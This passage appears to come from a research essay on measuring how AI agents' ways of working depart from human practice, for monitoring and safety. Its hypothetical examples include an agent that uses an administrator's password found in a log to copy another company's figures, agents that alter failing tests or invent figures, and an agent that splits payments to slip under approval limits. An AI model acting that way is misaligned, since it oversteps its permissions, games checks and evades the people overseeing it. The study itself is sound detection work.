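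The agent still had different habits. Typed characters made up 73.6% of its keystrokes and 42.6% of people's, while navigation keys made up 14.2% and 42.4%. Deletions were 0.9% of its keystrokes and 8.2% of people's, perhaps because it made fewer typing mistakes. Its repeated attempts scored between 74 and 86 on the four measures of similarity, and were much more alike than different people's attempts. Like the agent that always plays A, it can therefore match people well without sharing their mix of behaviour.

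Timing can reveal differences that don't appear in a list of actions. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) recorded people, agents and simpler bots visiting websites. A typical visit lasted about 40 seconds for both people and agents, but the median gap between requests to the site was 0.6 seconds for people and 3.2 seconds for agents. Four classifiers each correctly labelled all 24 human visits in the test. But the classifiers could also use technical details of the browser, so their success doesn't show that the agents made different decisions from people.

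In software development, direct comparisons are harder to find. *An Empirical Study of Proactive Coding Assistants in Real-World Software Development* (2026) compared recordings of real programmers' activity with language models' imitations of it. The imitations went straight from problem to solution, without the browsing, repeated navigation and reversed edits in the real recordings. This shows how models portray programmers, but agents may behave differently when they fix bugs themselves. Agents' scores on coding tasks can't replace direct comparisons because, as *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) points out, performance shows whether a system succeeds but not how it operates.

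## Which measures could work for open-ended language model agents

Chess is unusually well suited to measuring departure from human practice. Every move comes from a fixed list, which for the program Allie contains 1,968 possible moves, according to *Chessformer*. The board and a few other details, such as whose turn it is, fully describe the situation. An agent that can write programs, send messages and browse the web has no fixed list of actions. Its situation includes its files, the pages it has read and everything it has done so far, so probably no person has ever been in exactly the same one.

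Agents' tasks can also be very long, and even a person who started with the same plan as the agent would probably be doing something different an hour later. Because an agent can do with one command what takes a person a hundred clicks, the two records may contain very different numbers of choices.

Another difficulty is that the same plan can be worded in many equivalent ways. Suppose 40% of people would take a certain next step, and a model of human behavior spreads that 40% evenly over 20 descriptions of it. Each description then has a probability of 2% and a surprisal of 3.9 nats, although the step has a surprisal of only 0.9 nats. A measure that scores the text would make a common step look unusual.

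### What a measure has to do

The cases in board games, strategic games and office work suggest six requirements for a useful measure:

1. It should compare the agent with a stated group of people at a stated date, and name the AI tools those people used.
2. It should score people against one another in the same way, to provide a human-to-human baseline.
3. It should control for skill, so that better or worse work doesn't count as a different way of working.
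4. It should use a sensible unit of choice, large enough to ignore keystrokes but small enough to show how someone did the work.
5. It should react to rare events, even if they happen in only one run out of hundreds.
6. It should be hard to satisfy with surface imitation, such as familiar step names for work that nobody did.

Researchers can provide a dated group and a human baseline for almost any measure if they collect the right data. Skill is harder to control for because office work has no standard skill rating like those in chess. One option is to compare only attempts that received similar marks. Failed attempts need to be compared separately, since people and agents are probably more likely to improvise or cheat when they are stuck.

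Researchers can check whether a measure rewards surface imitation before they rely on it. They could take a recording of someone copying figures from bills and edit it so that the figures have no source but the step names stay the same. If the score doesn't change, the measure can't detect invented figures.

### How the measures compare

The table rates the measures for use on open-ended agents, which is a much harder test than the settings where researchers developed them.

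| Measure | Human group and baseline | Control for skill | Unit of choice | Rare events | Surface imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal under a human predictor | Too little data so far | Only where ratings exist | Depends on the predictor | Good if small probabilities are accurate | Weak if it scores wording |
| KL or perplexity under a base model | No defined group | None | Token, which is too small | Good for totals, poor for averages | Weak |
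| Novelty counts | Good | None | Good for single events, poor for whole sequences | Good | Weak |
| Activation-based novelty | Possible but untried | Weak | Unclear | Unknown | Unknown |
| Human judges | Good | Good with matched work | Any | Good if they see the run | Good if they can check sources |
| Fitted behaviour programs | Good for repeated choices | Possible | Good for repeated choices | Poor | Fair |
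| Workflow matching | Good | Possible | Good | Poor when averaged | Weak |

#### Predictors and base models

Surprisal under a human predictor would be the best of these measures if a good predictor existed for open-ended work. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026), Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues tried to build something close to one from recordings of 20 people's phone use. Their model, LongNAP, receives a person's last 16 actions, looks up notes it made about that person's earlier behaviour, and predicts the next eight actions in words. A language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how similar the prediction is to what the person did. A score of 0.5 roughly means the main actions match but some details or the order of actions differ.

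LongNAP scored at least 0.5 on 17.1% of its predictions, and when it made 20 attempts, at least one reached 0.5 in 36.3% of cases. These are good results for such an open-ended problem, but the 17.1% rate is too low to leave much room for measuring departure from human practice. If LongNAP never predicted an agent's behaviour well, the agent's rate would be 0%, only about 17 percentage points below the rate for people.

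The predictor also works better for people it was trained on. Versions trained on one person had an average similarity score of 0.38 on that person's later behaviour, while a version trained on ten people averaged about 0.26 on five others. Comparing an agent with human practice requires predicting what people in general would do, so the second score is the more relevant one.

LongNAP doesn't directly give the probability of a particular action. Researchers could estimate it by drawing many predictions and counting how many match what the agent did, but with 1,000 draws they couldn't distinguish an action that people take once in 10,000 times from one they never take.

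Divergence from a base model is far easier to calculate, and developers can calculate it for every run. But the base model doesn't represent any particular group of people at a particular date, and its probabilities apply to tokens, so they depend on wording. An agent can also stay close to its base model while doing something people almost certainly wouldn't, as the teacher agent did when it fell silent. Developers could still use a high total, or a sudden jump within a run, as a reason to inspect that run, but a low total wouldn't be a good reason to skip the inspection.

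#### Novel events and activations

Almost every long sequence of actions is new, so counting new sequences would make everyone look unusual. Counting particular kinds of event is more promising. Cohen and colleagues define an event as any describable set of histories, and give the example of an agent whose next action will probably send an email to the White House. Researchers could list events such as opening a file outside the project folder or changing a test, and record which people ever did each one and in which agent runs it occurred.

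This requires a lot of people. If none of 20 people did something, the share of similar people who would do it could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 people. As with novelty in Go, the count also needs a separate measure of quality.

Activation-based novelty is much less ready for use. It requires access to the agent's network, and its results depend on how that network represents human work. Schut and colleagues could also compare human and machine play in a common format, chess positions, but office work has no such format. The method may eventually help explain why a run was unusual, but it can't yet measure how unusual the run was by human standards.

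#### Judges, fitted programs and workflows

Human judges can assess any kind of work and can notice problems that nobody thought to measure. Pairing human and agent work of similar quality would help stop them from taking work to be human just because it is skilled. Their judgments also depend heavily on what they are shown. A judge who sees only a finished spreadsheet may miss an invented number that a judge with the original bills would find.

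Their main disadvantage is the time they take. An annotator in Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' study needed about 25 minutes to label each recording, and the recordings averaged only 78 actions. At that rate, 200 agent runs would take about 83 hours.

Fitted behaviour programs need many examples of the same choice, as in the 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors. Long tasks contain some repeated choices. When code fails a test, for example, a developer can read the error, change the code, change the test or ask for help. Researchers could fit one program to people's choices in this situation and another to the agent's, then see how well each predicts the other group. This might show that the agent tends to change the test after a third failure, which the average number of test changes would not show. But the method produces simple programs that describe typical behaviour, so one bizarre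 response among thousands would barely affect the result.

Workflow matching is the best starting point of the seven because it uses a sensible unit and lets researchers compare people with one another. But the labels have to suit the work. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues designed theirs for ordinary desktop tasks, and suggest that programming may need others, such as debugging, refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and testing. Labels at one level can also hide large differences at another. For example, three screen reader users converted a file by what counts as the same method, but took 42, 70 and 100 actions.

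To catch invented figures, a workflow needs to record where information came from and where it went. Each number in a spreadsheet could link to the bill or web page it came from. A number without a source would then stand out, even if the step that produced it had an ordinary name.

### A combined procedure

No single measure meets all six requirements, but a combination could cover most of them. The procedure would work as follows:

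1. Researchers choose a task and recruit people of a stated skill level, recording the date and any AI tools they use. They run the agent many times with the same instructions, and keep failed attempts by both.
2. They describe every recording at two or more levels, such as the methods used and the sources of the information.
3. At each level, they calculate how far each person is from the most similar other person, and how far each agent run is from the most similar person.
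4. They rank the agent's distances against the human ones, and pick out runs that are further away than any person.
5. Experts examine those runs alongside human recordings, without knowing which are which.

The distance to the most similar person is a better measure here than the average distance to everyone. If 15 people use Excel and 5 write programs, an agent that writes programs would have a high average distance even though it works just like 5 of the people.

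#### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 20 accountants each enter the totals from 40 bills into a spreadsheet, and agents do the same task in 200 runs. Researchers score the distance between two attempts from 0 (identical) to 100 (nothing in common). They compare each accountant with the other 19, so they also compare each agent run with 19 accountants, leaving out one at random each time.

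In one run, the agent can't open three of the bills. It finds an administrator's password in a log file and uses it to copy figures from another company's accounts. Its methods look ordinary because everyone opens, searches, copies and edits files, but its sources of information are very unusual. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Group | Methods, average distance | Methods, largest distance | Sources, average distance | Sources, largest distance |
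|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 accountants | 18 | 30 | 5 | 12 |
| 199 ordinary agent runs | 20 | 34 | 6 | 15 |
| The run with the password | 24 | 24 | 80 | 80 |
| All 200 agent runs | 20.0 | 34 | 6.4 | 80 |

The strange run raises the agent's average distance for sources from 6.0 to 6.4. If the accountants' distances have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of their average is about 0.7, so a change of 0.4 would be easy to miss. The run is obvious in the ranking, however, because its distance is 80 and the largest human distance is 12.

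Some ordinary runs will exceed the human maximum too. If the agent worked exactly as people do, each run would have roughly a 1 in 21 chance of being further away than all 20 accountants. About ten of the 200 runs would do so at each level, or up to 19 across both levels. A count of 18 such runs is therefore no evidence that the agent departs from human practice. The size of the largest distance is much better evidence.

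Experts would then review 18 agent runs and, for comparison, the 20 accountants' recordings. At 25 minutes each, this would take about 16 hours. They could finish much sooner by starting with the largest distances.

#### How many runs and how many people

In March, METR (2026) described a collection of about 230 tasks and said that it typically has each model attempt each task eight times. If an agent does something strange in one out of 200 runs of a task, there is a 96% chance that the behavior won't appear in eight runs. That chance is still 37% with 200 runs, and it takes about 600 runs to reduce it to below 5%.

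If the behaviour can occur on any task, researchers don't need hundreds of runs of each task. Running each of 230 tasks eight times gives 1,840 runs, about nine of which would contain the strange behaviour. But this would probably miss behaviour that occurs on only one of the tasks.

The procedure is affordable for short tasks but expensive for long ones. The freelancers in Wang and colleagues' office study charged an average of $24.79 per task, and one of the agents cost $2.39. At those prices, 20 people would cost about $500 and 200 agent runs about $480. Paying 20 people $50 an hour for a 20-hour task would cost $20,000, not including the cost of labelling the recordings.

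### Which records of human work exist

Researchers have recorded a lot of human work, but they have rarely recorded several people doing the same long task. Apart from the recordings already described, the main sources are METR's timed tasks, its study of open-source developers (METR, 2026), and OpenCUA, a project that recorded people using computers. *VideoAgentTrek* (2025) used 154 hours of OpenCUA's recordings to train a model that detects mouse and keyboard actions in videos.

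| Record | Size | People per task | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's timed tasks | About 230 tasks | Few | Summarised as completion times |
| METR's developer study | 57 developers, over 800 tasks | One, since developers chose their own tasks | Working times, often hard to measure |
| Office recordings by Wang and colleagues | 48 recordings of 16 tasks | 3 | About a quarter involved AI tools |
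| A11y-CUA, used by Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues | 60 tasks | 16 (8 sighted, 8 blind or low-vision) | Short, everyday tasks |
| OpenCUA recordings in *VideoAgentTrek* | 154 hours, 771,945 actions | Mostly different tasks | Little repetition |
| Phone recordings used by Shaikh and colleagues | 1,837 hours, 359,219 actions, 20 people | No set tasks | Private phone use |
| Code histories on GitHub | Very large | Usually one | Finished changes, increasingly written by AI |

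An important advantage of METR's tasks is that people generally receive the same instructions and tools as the agents (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). But METR reduces the human work to an average of the successful completion times, and uses other estimates where it lacks reliable times. In January, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which is still small.

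A baseline from only a few people is uncertain, even for speed alone. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the estimated time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the estimates by 28% to 47%. Comparing whole ways of working probably requires more people than comparing times, because ways of working can differ in more respects.

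The phone recordings date from March and April 2021, so AI agents could not have changed what people did in them. They come from a collection of about 170 million screenshots from 257 adults. The data are so sensitive that Shaikh and colleagues had to work on secure servers. They also published software that turns a person's ordinary computer use into descriptions of actions, which could make it much easier to collect new records. Its descriptions contain errors, and they were less accurate when the software had screenshots but no mouse and keyboard data, as is the case with the phone recordings.

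#### The shrinking supply of work without AI

In its developer study, METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the group without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder. New records of work without AI may therefore come increasingly from unusual people and tasks.

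Old code histories avoid this problem, but they show only the changes that developers saved, so they leave out most of the false starts. Recent histories are harder to interpret because AI wrote some of the code. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote about 4% of GitHub commits (saved changes to code).

Researchers could instead accept that human practice now includes AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Each worked with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

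"People using AI in 2026" is too broad a description of a reference group, which should also name the model they used. If that model is the same one that drives the agent, then the more work people handed over to it, the more the comparison measures the model against itself, and the smaller the agent's apparent departure from human practice will be.

### What high and low scores mean for safety

An agent with a low score can still cause harm, since people also cheat and steal. Cohen and colleagues assume only that the people an agent imitates can be trusted to avoid the particular bad outcomes under study.

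Suppose one accountant in 1,000 would falsify a figure in a certain task. A policy that copied accountants perfectly would have a KL divergence of zero from them, but it would falsify about 1,000 figures in a million runs.

A high departure score often has a harmless explanation. In the office study, on tasks that agents and people both completed successfully, agents took 88.3% less time and 96.4% fewer actions, largely because they wrote programs. Cleaning 10,000 rows of data with a program is a large departure from editing them by hand, but it is also less likely to introduce errors.

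People can differ just as much for reasons unrelated to danger. In Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues' study, moving around the screen made up 70.8% of blind participants' actions and 39.7% of sighted participants'. Any measure that treated distance from sighted people as a warning sign would flag nearly every blind person.

Researchers therefore need to check for harm separately. They could list actions that an agent must never take, such as using someone else's password, and search every run for those actions, whether or not people also take them. Measuring departure is most useful for finding harmful behaviour that nobody thought to list.

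Measuring departure over a whole run can also reveal where safeguards designed for people may fail. A company might require a manager's approval for any payment above $1,000, assuming that its staff won't spend weeks splitting a large sum into tiny payments. An agent could make 10,000 payments of $10 in a few minutes. Each payment would look normal, so the company would detect the departure only by looking at the whole run.
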